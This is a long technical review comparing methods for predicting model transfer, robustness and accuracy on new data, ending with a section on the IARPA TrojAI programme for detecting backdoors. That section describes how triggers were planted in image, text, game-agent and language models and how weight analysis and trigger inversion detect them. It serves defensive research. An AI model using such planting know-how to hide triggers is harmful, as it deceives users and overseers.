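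The pattern did not extend to corrupted images, possibly because corruption leaves the classes unchanged, so the network still needs only the distinctions it learned. For these images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the geometric patterns differed between types of corruption. Low D and Ψ are therefore a possible sign of trouble when reusing the features on new classes, not of fragility in general.

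### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from PyTorch's collection, each with two sets of ImageNet-trained weights, which they call v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. To measure D and Ψ, they drew two ImageNet classes with 50 pictures each, and repeated this 100 times. They then trained linear probes for nine other datasets, covering pets, flowers, food, wildlife, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

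Their rule predicts that the set with higher D and higher Ψ will transfer better. It applies only if both differences exceed the sum of the two sets' standard errors. This threshold is lenient, because the difference in a single measure would exceed it by chance about 16% of the time if the errors were equal, independent and normally distributed.

Chou and colleagues report that the rule was right in 73.02% of comparisons, against 37.22% for ImageNet accuracy, but the two percentages cover different comparisons. The first is 92 out of 126, from the 14 architectures with a verdict in the published table. The second matches 67 out of 180, which is every architecture on every dataset. The paper's text has 15 architectures with a verdict, but that would make 135 comparisons rather than 126.

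A recount from the table puts the rules on the same 126 comparisons:

| Rule for choosing | Right, out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher D and Ψ | 92 | 73% |
| Always v1 | 85 | 67% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 | 32% |

The one tie counts for none of them. Accuracy does even worse when counted this way than in the headline result, so these developers would have been wrong to rely on it. But always choosing v1, without looking at the features, does almost as well as the geometry. Judging from the total of 67, accuracy was right about half the time on the six architectures where the geometry gave no verdict. A developer who followed the geometry where it gave a verdict and accuracy elsewhere would have been right in about 66% of all 180 comparisons.

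D and Ψ favoured v1 in 13 of the 14 pairs, so the geometry and the always-v1 rule differ on only one architecture. The table below shows where the successes came from. Its last column is the average difference in probe accuracy between v1 and v2 over the nine datasets.

| Architecture | Predicted better | Predictions right | Advantage of v1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet, eight versions | v1 | 58 of 72 | 4.5 |
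| ResNet-152 | v1 | 7 of 9 | 2.9 |
| MobileNet | v1 | 7 of 9 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | v1 | 7 of 9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | v1 | 4 of 9 | −2.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 1 of 9 | −2.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | v2 | 8 of 9 | −2.6 |

Eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets, a family of convolutional networks that share a design. The rule was right in 81% of the RegNet comparisons and 63% of the others. Its entire lead over always choosing v1 comes from WideResNet-50, where it correctly chose v2. Averaged over the 14 pairs, choosing by geometry gains 2.5 points of probe accuracy over choosing by ImageNet accuracy, and always choosing v1 gains 2.3.

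One could object that nobody would have known in advance to choose v1. Chou and colleagues took their hypothesis from the CIFAR-10 sweep before applying it to these models, which makes its success more impressive than a pattern found afterwards. But the rule gave the same answer 13 times out of 14, so these results provide little evidence that it can tell good v1 weights from bad ones.

The results also depended on the new task. The rule was right for all 14 pairs on food and 13 on flowers, but for only seven on places and four on pets. On pets, the more accurate ImageNet weights were better in 11 pairs, perhaps because ImageNet has many dog categories. The differences on pets were at most about two points, whereas on aircraft some RegNets scored more than 15 points lower with the new weights.

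Other measures of the features did about as well. Chou and colleagues tried the participation ratio, numerical rank, distances within classes and a measure of how far each class has collapsed to a point, alone and in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%. Some combinations slightly outperformed D and Ψ, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because each measure can yield predictions for a different set of architectures.

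None of this supports comparing different architectures by D and Ψ, and Chou and colleagues do not recommend it. MobileNet's v1 weights have an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 8.32 and 0.907 for ViT-H/14's v2 weights. Yet the ViT's probes were more accurate on all nine datasets, including by 36 points on cars. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy, which was 88.55% for the ViT and 74.04% for MobileNet, would have led to the right choice.

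The advantage may also disappear if the developer trains the whole network on the new task. Chou and colleagues did this with 6,149 training images of flowers and 8,144 of cars. Networks that started from the v1 weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both sets of weights led to similar final performance.

### One recipe behind many of the pairs

A change in how PyTorch's developers trained their models could explain much of the pattern. They retrained the most popular models in TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, with a recipe they had developed on ResNet-50, and accuracy rose by about three points on average. According to PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives*, the recipe runs for 600 epochs, blends training images, erases random patches and averages the weights over time. It also uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give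 the correct class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%.

The convolutional pairs may therefore be one comparison between an old and a new training recipe, repeated on related networks. If the new recipe harms transfer, v1 will repeatedly transfer better, and any measurement that the recipe also changes will seem to predict the result. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* had already found that the default training settings for Inception, another image network, produced features that were worse for reuse. A developer who knew this might have been wary of the new weights without measuring anything.

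The training recipe and the feature geometry could also both explain transfer, if the recipe harms transfer by compressing the features. The best evidence for this is WideResNet-50. Its v2 weights were more accurate on ImageNet than its v1 weights, as usual, but they had higher D and Ψ and transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. Geometry would therefore have favored the weights that transferred better, while a preference for old weights would not, although this is only one pair of models.

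The three vision transformers provide a different test because each one's two sets of weights start from the same pretrained network, rather than coming from an old and a new recipe. For v1, developers froze that network and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet, and for v2 they trained the whole network further on ImageNet. If specializing in ImageNet compresses features and makes them less useful for other datasets, v2 should do worse on them. D and Ψ fell from v1 to v2 in all three cases, but the prediction was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. For the largest model, ViT-H/14, v2 did better on seven datasets, including by 10 points on wildlife. These results suggest that further training can compress features and still add information that other tasks need.

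### Weight statistics in 15 groups of models

Chou and colleagues' measurements require pictures from the original classes, but a weight statistic can be computed without them. As the first section described, Bae and colleagues chose one such statistic for each of 15 groups of models.

One of these statistics is the stable rank, the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. The stable rank is 4 when the squared values are 1, 1, 1 and 1, but about 1.2 when they are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Other statistics measure the overall size of the weights, how much that size varies between layers, or how much of the spectrum resembles random noise.

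Bae and colleagues gave every model in a group the same test, training a linear probe on familiar data and measuring how much accuracy the probe lost on unfamiliar data. For most of the image models, the unfamiliar data were ImageNet pictures with strong noise. For some language models, the unfamiliar data were questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which were designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues.

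In the table, a positive correlation means that models with a higher value, or with more parameters, lost more accuracy.

| Group | Models | Chosen weight statistic | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-Neo (text) | 16 | 0.714 | 0.584 |
| Chronos, Timer, Sundial (time series) | 8 | 0.714 | 0.282 |
| ProGen2, ProtGPT2, RITA (proteins) | 10 | 0.817 | −0.364 |
| BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (text) | 10 | 0.808 | 0.299 |
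| ESM, AnKH, AMPLIFY (proteins) | 11 | −0.891 | 0.149 |
| NT-v2, AgroNT (genomes) | 7 | 0.829 | 0.750 |
| CLIP, SigLIP (images) | 6 | 0.750 | −0.865 |
| DINO, DINOv2 (images) | 5 | 0.800 | −0.745 |
| ViT, DeiT (images) | 7 | 0.714 | −0.950 |
| Swin (images) | 8 | 0.893 | −0.750 |
| ResNet, ConvNeXt (images) | 7 | −0.829 | −0.918 |
| wav2vec2 (speech) | 6 | 0.800 | 0.636 |
| Mamba (text) | 5 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
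| Mamba-2 (text) | 5 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| RWKV (text) | 5 | −1.000 | 1.000 |

The averages in the first section, 0.824 for the chosen statistics and 0.686 for the number of parameters, use the correlations' absolute values. Each figure in the table is the median of the correlations calculated by leaving out one model at a time. This checks that no single model is responsible for the result, but it does not test the choice of statistic, because Bae and colleagues chose it using the accuracy losses of the same models.

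### What choosing the best statistic does to a correlation

An average that ignores signs is positive even for pure noise, and small groups make it larger. In groups of these sizes, a random statistic would average about 0.33. Keeping the best of ten unrelated random statistics in each group would raise the average to about 0.7. The chance level for Bae and colleagues is probably lower than that, because their statistics overlap and their theory narrowed the candidates. They acknowledge that their p-values do not correct for the selection. The number of parameters involved no selection, so the difference between the two averages understates how far its 0.686 is above chance.

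The larger groups provide better evidence. Correlations of −0.891 among 11 protein models and 0.714 among 16 text models would be unlikely to arise by chance, even as the best of ten attempts. But Bae and colleagues also removed four models from three of the groups, including two from the protein group, because they did not fit the pattern. Removing a model for this reason strengthens the correlation whether or not the theory is right.

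The direction of the association also varies. For the wav2vec2 speech models, accuracy fell more on one test when the chosen statistic was larger. On another speech test, with five of the six models, the loss appears to have grown as the statistic fell. For the ESM, AnKH and AMPLIFY group, the correlation is −0.891, but in another of the paper's comparisons, based partly on an earlier selection of models, what appears to be the same statistic has a correlation of 0.750. A developer who got the direction wrong would systematically choose the worst models.

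Model size was a more consistent guide for images. Larger models lost less accuracy in all five image groups, and the correlation averaged 0.85 in magnitude, compared with 0.80 for the chosen statistics. Bae and colleagues count two of these groups as wins for the weight statistic, even though model size had the stronger correlation, because they had expected larger models to lose more accuracy. A developer choosing an image model could ignore that expectation and take the larger one. For text, time series and proteins, the weight statistics had a clearer advantage in several groups, especially the BERT models and the two protein groups.

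Bae and colleagues recorded their three predictions on new families in advance, which avoids the selection problem, but two of the predictions compared only two models each, so a coin flip would have had a 50% chance of getting each one right. One of these pairs was AMPLIFY, which later joined the main protein group. Bae and colleagues correctly ranked its larger model ahead of the smaller one, but they also forecast that the larger model would be fragile and lose about 53 points. It lost 13 and was the most robust model in the set. They attribute the error to a difference in architecture within the group, so even 15 groups may be too few.

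The third prediction, for models of brain recordings, is stronger evidence because it is based on 11 models and a correlation of 0.822. But the 11 exclude LUNA-base, which had the smallest loss of accuracy despite a high value of the statistic. Bae and colleagues suggest that LUNA-base did not fit the pattern because its developers trained it on much more data. That may be true, but a user would have to know about the exception in advance.

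Bae and colleagues' theory also seems to conflict with the findings of Chou and colleagues. Bae and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that accuracy falls more on shifted data when features spread over more directions. Chou and colleagues found that networks with more spread-out features do better on new classes. Both could be right because the tasks differ. Extra directions may carry details needed for new classes while also giving noise more ways to disrupt the classification of old ones. If so, whether a network's features are too compressed or too spread out depends on what the developer wants to do with them.

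### Choosing between two downloads

The developer with two sets of ResNet-50 weights and an aircraft task should not assume that the extra 4.7 points of ImageNet accuracy will carry over. ResNet-50 was one of the 20 architectures that Chou and colleagues examined, but their table gives no conclusion for it. In related networks, however, the newer weights scored at least 12 points lower on aircraft when the features stayed fixed. This was true of all eight RegNet pairs and ResNet-152.

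If the more accurate set did have lower D and Ψ, that would be a further, modest reason for caution. The rule was right about three times in four, mostly on one family of networks and after one change of recipe. To choose between two different architectures, the developer would do better to compare ImageNet accuracy. If the developer plans to retrain the whole network on several thousand pictures, the choice may hardly matter.

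A weight statistic would help only if someone had already measured how similar models fail. Bae and colleagues recommend at least four reference models to establish the direction of the relationship in a new domain, but the small groups in their study suggest that four is too few. Anyone with such measurements should first check whether the number of parameters predicts the failures just as well.

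The developer can often settle the question by training a linear probe on each set of features. This requires labelled pictures of aircraft, but not many if the difference is large. For one of the larger RegNets, probe accuracy on aircraft was 41.8% with the old weights and 28.0% with the new ones. On 200 test pictures, a gap of that size would be nearly three standard errors. A gap of one or two points would be too small to detect with that many pictures, but then choosing the worse weights would make little difference to accuracy.

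## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Testing a linear probe requires labelled examples, which are sometimes unavailable. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays from its own scanners but no radiologist free to label them. If the task is the same and only the images are new, the hospital can still run a model on them and try to estimate the model's accuracy from its answers.

The simplest method uses the model's average confidence on the new images as an estimate of its accuracy. This estimate is too high if the model is overconfident. The hospital can get more evidence by comparing the answers of several models.

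### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

For many pairs of datasets, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data gives points close to a rising straight line, a pattern that researchers named accuracy-on-the-line in 2021. The models that do best on familiar data then also do best on the new data. With the line's slope and intercept, one could calculate how much accuracy each model would lose, but fitting the line requires labels for the new data.

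In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement can serve as a substitute that requires no labels. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. They examined hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 collections of new data. Where accuracy lay close to a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The researchers call this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

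There is no obvious reason for the lines to match, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. The match may depend on the type of model. On foggy versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracies of random forests and other simpler methods fell on the same line as those of the neural networks, but their agreement followed different lines.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a hospital has three models, A, B and C, that another hospital developed. Their accuracies on the other hospital's labelled images are 92%, 88% and 82%. The first hospital runs all three models on those images and on its own unlabelled images, then counts how often each pair of models agrees on each set.

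| Pair | Agreement on familiar images | Agreement on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 78% |
| A and C | 85% | 72% |
| B and C | 80% | 66% |

Each drop of 5 points in the first column goes with a drop of 6 points in the second, so the slope is 6/5, or 1.2. The intercept is 78 − 1.2 × 90 = −30. The hospital now assumes that accuracy follows the same line:

accuracy on new images = 1.2 × accuracy on familiar images − 30.

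For model A this gives 1.2 × 92 − 30 = 80.4%. The estimates for B and C are 75.6% and 68.4%.

Real agreement rates don't fall exactly on a line, so Baek and colleagues find the best fit by least squares. Before fitting, they apply a probit transform to every rate, which makes the relationship straighter by stretching the scale near 100%. The transform is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, and it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. One of their test sets was CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that imitates CIFAR-10. For a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the line they fitted to agreement gives an estimate of 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1. The line they fitted to the true accuracies, using labels, gives 80.6%.

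This basic method, ALine-S, uses agreement only to find the line. Two models with the same accuracy on familiar data therefore always get the same estimate, and the method can't find the sounder of two equally accurate models, such as copies that differ only in their random seed. A second method, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. For each pair, it estimates the average of the two models' accuracies as

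agreement on new data + slope × (average accuracy on familiar data − agreement on familiar data).

For A and B, that is 78 + 1.2 × (90 − 90), or 78%. Three models make three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the accuracies that fit them best.

### Errors of the estimates

Baek and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracies on ten datasets. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for ALine-D and three other methods on six of them. Thresholded confidence sets a cut-off so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the model's known accuracy, then uses the share of new inputs above the same cut-off as the estimate. The method in the last column uses the agreement between two models as the estimate of their accuracy.

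| New data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another imitation | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

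On the eight datasets where agreement closely followed a line, ALine-D had an average error of 1.5 points, only slightly better than the 1.9 points of thresholded confidence, its best rival. Its more useful advantage is that a user can get a warning of unreliable estimates without labels, by checking how closely agreement follows a line. The fit was poor on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where the R² was 0.23 and 0.42, and the errors were also largest there. On CIFAR-10.1 and the fog images, the R² was at least 0.97.

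The user also needs several models. Baek and colleagues had at least 150 for most datasets but found that saved copies from different stages of a single training run could be enough. ALine-D's average error on such copies was 2.2 points for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points for ImageNetV2, an imitation of the ImageNet test set.

Labelling a small random sample is a strong alternative to estimating accuracy from agreement. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, testing it on 200 randomly chosen new images gives an average error of about 2.3 percentage points, and this doesn't depend on any linear relationship holding. The same 200 labels can be used to test every model the hospital is considering. Estimating accuracy from agreement is therefore most useful when even a few hundred labels are too expensive, or when the data change too often for people to keep labelling them.

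### Models adapted from the same base

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and adapt it with a little further training. Copies adapted from the same base may make many of the same mistakes. If they agree almost as often on new data as on familiar data, the accuracy estimated from the fitted line will hardly fall.

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried to make the copies differ enough by varying the order of the training examples, the subset of examples used, or the random starting weights of the final layer. Only varying the starting weights reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures, the estimates of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 15% when the copies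 had different starting weights in the final layer and 37% when they differed only in the order of the examples. These errors are relative to the true accuracy (estimating 55% when the truth is 50% is a 10% error), so they are not comparable with the percentage points in the earlier table.

With suitably varied models, ALine-D did much better than thresholded confidence on some language tasks. For question-answering models tested on text from Reddit, its estimation error was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for thresholded confidence. On ImageNetV2 it did worse, at 8.4% compared with 3.0%. The comparison leaves out datasets where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, which is reasonable because a user could apply the same filter without labels. The method was unreliable for foundation models not adapted to the task, so a customer who can only send questions to several companies' models can't rely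 on it.

### Shortcuts that models share

The estimate relies on models disagreeing more as they become less accurate. That can fail if they all learn the same shortcut. Suppose most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Many models will then label an outdoor cat a dog, so they will agree on the wrong answer.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training 500 models on each of six datasets, three of which contained such a spurious correlation. In a typical setup, a majority group made up 90% of the familiar data and a minority group 10%, while the new data had equal numbers of each. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on the datasets without a spurious correlation. On the other three, accuracy followed a curve even after the probit transform, and agreement followed a different curve above it, so estimates from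 agreement would be too high.

In some ranges of the curve, the models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Suppose one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 95% and 40%. The second model has the higher average on the familiar data, where the majority makes up 90% of examples (89.5% to 87%), but the lower average on the new data, where the two groups are equal in size (67.5% to 75%).

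There is good evidence that shortcuts cause the bend. In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the number of training images and the size of each group fixed and changed only how strongly the shortcut predicted the label. The relationship curved more as the shortcut became stronger. Agreement also follows a curve, which a user might notice, but a short piece of that curve can look straight if the available models have similar accuracies.

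### Wrong labels and wrong intercepts

The shortcuts that Liang and colleagues studied curved the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data, but noisy training labels can reverse its slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. Among networks that fitted clean training labels perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar images also did better on new ones. When the researchers corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5 and the networks memorized them all, the relationship became negative.

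They argue that a network has to use irrelevant details to memorize a wrong label, and that those details change in the new data. More data may not help, because the number of wrong labels to memorize grows too. In these datasets, the relationship seems to reverse only when the network memorizes wrong labels and the data also contain misleading clues. It stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that had not fully fitted the noisy labels, and misleading clues alone did not reverse it. A noise probability of 0.5 is severe, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits, low levels of noise left the relationship positive. Developers can reduce the risk by stopping training before the network has memorized the wrong labels.

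A third failure, a mismatch between intercepts, is harder to notice. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyzes simplified networks that have a random first layer and predict a number instead of a category. It proves that in some conditions a network's error and the disagreement between two such networks follow straight lines with the same slope, but the intercepts can differ. Whether disagreement follows a line at all depends partly on whether the two networks share their training data or random weights.

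If the same thing happened in the hospital example, the agreement line might have an intercept of −30 and the accuracy line an intercept of −35, so every estimate would be 5 points too high. The agreement rates would still lie exactly on a straight line, so the check that Baek and colleagues recommend would not detect the error. A few hundred labels for the new images would reveal an error of this size, but they would also let the hospital measure accuracy directly.

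### Subsets where the better models do worse

Even a correct estimate of average accuracy can hide groups of cases on which the seemingly better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present OODSelect, a method to search for such groups. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar examples, and record which new examples it classifies correctly. For a chosen number S, they then look for the S new examples on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their accuracy on familiar data.

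There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each new example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. Both accuracies go through the probit transform first. Salaudeen and colleagues repeat the search for many values of S and report the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

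The table gives these subsets for six datasets, with two hospitals counted separately for the tissue slides. The first two correlation columns use Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. A few unusual models can dominate it. The last correlation column uses Spearman's rank correlation.

| New data | Examples | Selected | Pearson, all | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
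|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
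| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results. That is reasonable for the chest X-rays and the online comments, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for hospital 5, so the reversal in those two cases probably depends on a minority of unusual models.

### Could the search find reversals by chance?

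A search like this will nearly always find something in the models it searches. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 new images right and model B gets 70. Only A is right on 20 of the images, and only B is right on 10. Dropping 11 of the 20 that only A got right leaves 89 images, on which B scores 70 and A scores 69. If the two models' errors were random, B's lead on this subset would be due to chance, and another pair of models would not repeat it.

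Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose between versions of the search and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. A subset of examples that merely fitted chance patterns in the first group of models should not produce a reversal in the last. Models with related designs may share the same chance patterns, however, so in a further test they kept whole families of architectures apart. ResNets, for instance, were used either for selection or for testing, but not both. For the chest X-rays, the reversal weakened but did not disappear.

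Random subsets of the same size as the selected ones kept the strong positive correlation. This rules out small samples as the cause, but it doesn't test the effect of searching for subsets. Separately selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict.

The selected examples may also just be difficult or wrongly labelled. Salaudeen and colleagues checked this with the examples that the most models got wrong, where the correlation was usually near zero. Hospital 5 was an exception, with a rank correlation of −0.74 on its 2,500 most difficult images, compared with 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose. The check is also a weak test for wrong labels. When there are only two possible answers, a better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabelled case and be marked wrong, while a poor model may give the false answer and be marked right. Such cases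 would reverse the correlation without being the ones that most models get wrong.

The held-out models were tested on the same examples as the earlier models, and nobody has shown that the same kinds of patient or photograph would produce a reversal in a new sample.

### The chest X-rays

For the largest subset, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The familiar images came from four public collections, and the new ones came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single institution. Across all the new images, models that were more accurate on the familiar images also tended to be more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.85. On a selected 30,000 of the new images, the correlation was −0.99. It weakened to −0.83 at 50,000 images and −0.46 at 55,000 (−0.60 in a separate plot in the paper), and was close to zero at 60,000.

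On about three-quarters of the images, models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to do worse. The overall trend was still positive because these models had a large enough advantage on the remaining quarter. The correlation of −0.46 on the larger subset means that accuracy on familiar images explains only about 21% of the variation between models there. The best model didn't necessarily become the worst, and the correlation doesn't show how many points of accuracy the better models lost. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy would still do well to choose by accuracy on familiar images.

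Normal X-rays made up 39% of the selected images and 38% of the full set, so the search does not seem to have produced a reversal by choosing mostly normal or mostly abnormal images. Such a choice could have caused one because some models call more images abnormal than others. The selection differed from the full set in other ways, including patients' sex and race and the presence of medical devices. The prevalence of "Pleural Other", a category that covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs, was 68% in the selection and 61% overall.

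Salaudeen and colleagues infer that the models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A seven-point difference in prevalence is only indirect evidence for this, because the reversal could come from other patients in the subset. Comparing the models' accuracy on patients with and without each condition would test the inference directly.

The other datasets have less information about each example. Among the wildlife photographs, OODSelect tended to choose infrared shots and partly hidden animals, and to leave out daylight shots of centred animals, which resemble the training pictures. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked other AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the answers were inconsistent and included a suggestion that the everyday photographs were X-rays.

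A hospital could not use OODSelect without labels, because the search requires the correct answer for every new image. Agreement between models would not identify the affected patients either, since it gives one estimate for the whole collection. If the hospital records each patient's condition or scanner, it can calculate agreement for each group, but the estimate will still be too high in any group where the models share a shortcut.

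## Tests against planted backdoors and privacy leaks

If a scan of an ordinary model finds no hidden weakness, the user can't tell whether the model is sound or the scan missed something. Researchers can instead test a detector by planting a flaw in some models and checking whether the detector can tell them from models without it. They have often done this with backdoors, hidden responses that a model gives only when its input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might work normally except when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it.

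Researchers can also measure privacy leaks in models they have trained themselves. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who correctly infers that someone's record was included learns that the person has the disease.

Ordinary test accuracy reveals neither backdoors nor privacy leaks. A standard test set rarely contains the trigger that activates a backdoor, so a model with a backdoor can still score well. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2025) reports slightly lower test accuracy in classifiers with backdoors, but a small average difference can't identify an individual model. Membership inference exploits differences between a model's outputs on its training records and on other records.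 Test accuracy can't show these differences because it is measured only on the other records.

### How TrojAI built its models

TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, produced 19,264 models for testing backdoor detectors. About half of the models had backdoors, which the programme called trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks that classify PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme built and used them.

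The test team made images for the early image classifiers by placing pictures of traffic signs on street photographs. In some training images they added a trigger, such as a red polygon, and changed the label, so the network learned to misclassify signs with the trigger. In many cases they also put the trigger on other types of sign and left those labels correct, so the trigger alone was not enough to change the answer. Some triggers worked only in one position or colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole image. In text models the trigger was a word or short phrase. In a simple game, an altered view of the board made an agent walk into lava that it normally avoided.

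A badly trained network's errors can look like a backdoor, so the team left out models that were not accurate enough. They also tried to make the networks resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training to cause a mistake. These steps made the comparison fairer, but they probably also made the clean models more reliable than the ones people usually download, so a detector may raise more false alarms in normal use.

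In each round, competing teams received a public set of labelled models and submitted a detector, which NIST ran on a hidden test set without internet access. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could adapt a detector to the test set by trial and error. For most rounds, the organizers kept a third set of models to check for this.

### Weight analysis and trigger search

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. One simple version uses only the last layer. If a trigger sends every input to the same class, the network has to map an unusually wide range of features to that class, and the weights leading to it tend to have a large sum. Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier, can check whether one class's sum stands out. It divides the distance between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the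 values. If the sums for nine classes range from 3 to 4 and the tenth is 9, Q is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 0.83, compared with 0.17 if the tenth were 4.2.

Other versions compute many statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest eigenvalues and the stable rank. A classifier then uses these statistics to estimate the probability that a new model has a backdoor. Training the classifier requires a varied collection of models already labeled as clean or backdoored.

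Trigger search, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program picks a possible target class and adjusts a patch on ordinary images until the model assigns them to that class, then repeats this for the other classes. A planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one, so a small patch that works for one class is a sign of a backdoor. Trigger search is closer to a stress test than an indicator, because it looks for the failure directly. It can also produce the reconstructed trigger as evidence, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

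The search can be slow. In one round on object detection, where a model finds and labels objects in a picture, teams had 10 minutes per model, but several existing search methods needed 50 hours on average. One team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

### Detection scores

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in each of ten rounds. A dash means their main results for that approach omit the round.

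| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger search and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game agents, regular lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game agents, random lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PDF malware classifiers | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
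| Network traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because each is the best of several attempts. On the PDF classifiers, for instance, one form of weight analysis scored only 0.67. The scores for game agents in the last column also seem to come from a method that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choices, rather than one that reconstructs a trigger.

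Even so, the table shows that weights can contain a lot of information about planted backdoors, especially in small models. In a comparison using the same dataset and trigger type, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a larger network can be spread over many small changes. They also point out that larger models produce more statistics, so the classifier overfits more easily when it has few labelled models to learn from.

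A detector can have a good AUC and still give unreliable probabilities. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. On the network traffic models, weight analysis had a cross-entropy of 0.97, while a detector that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.69. Weight analysis ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities were misleading if taken literally. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so false alarms would be a larger share of all alarms wherever backdoors are rarer.

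### Carrying a detector over to new models

The object detectors show how much a test's score can depend on which models it is tried on. The 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, and the 2023 round used more of both. A linear classifier applied to the models' weights scored 0.96 in 2022 but 0.52 in 2023, barely better than guessing. The best trigger search fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

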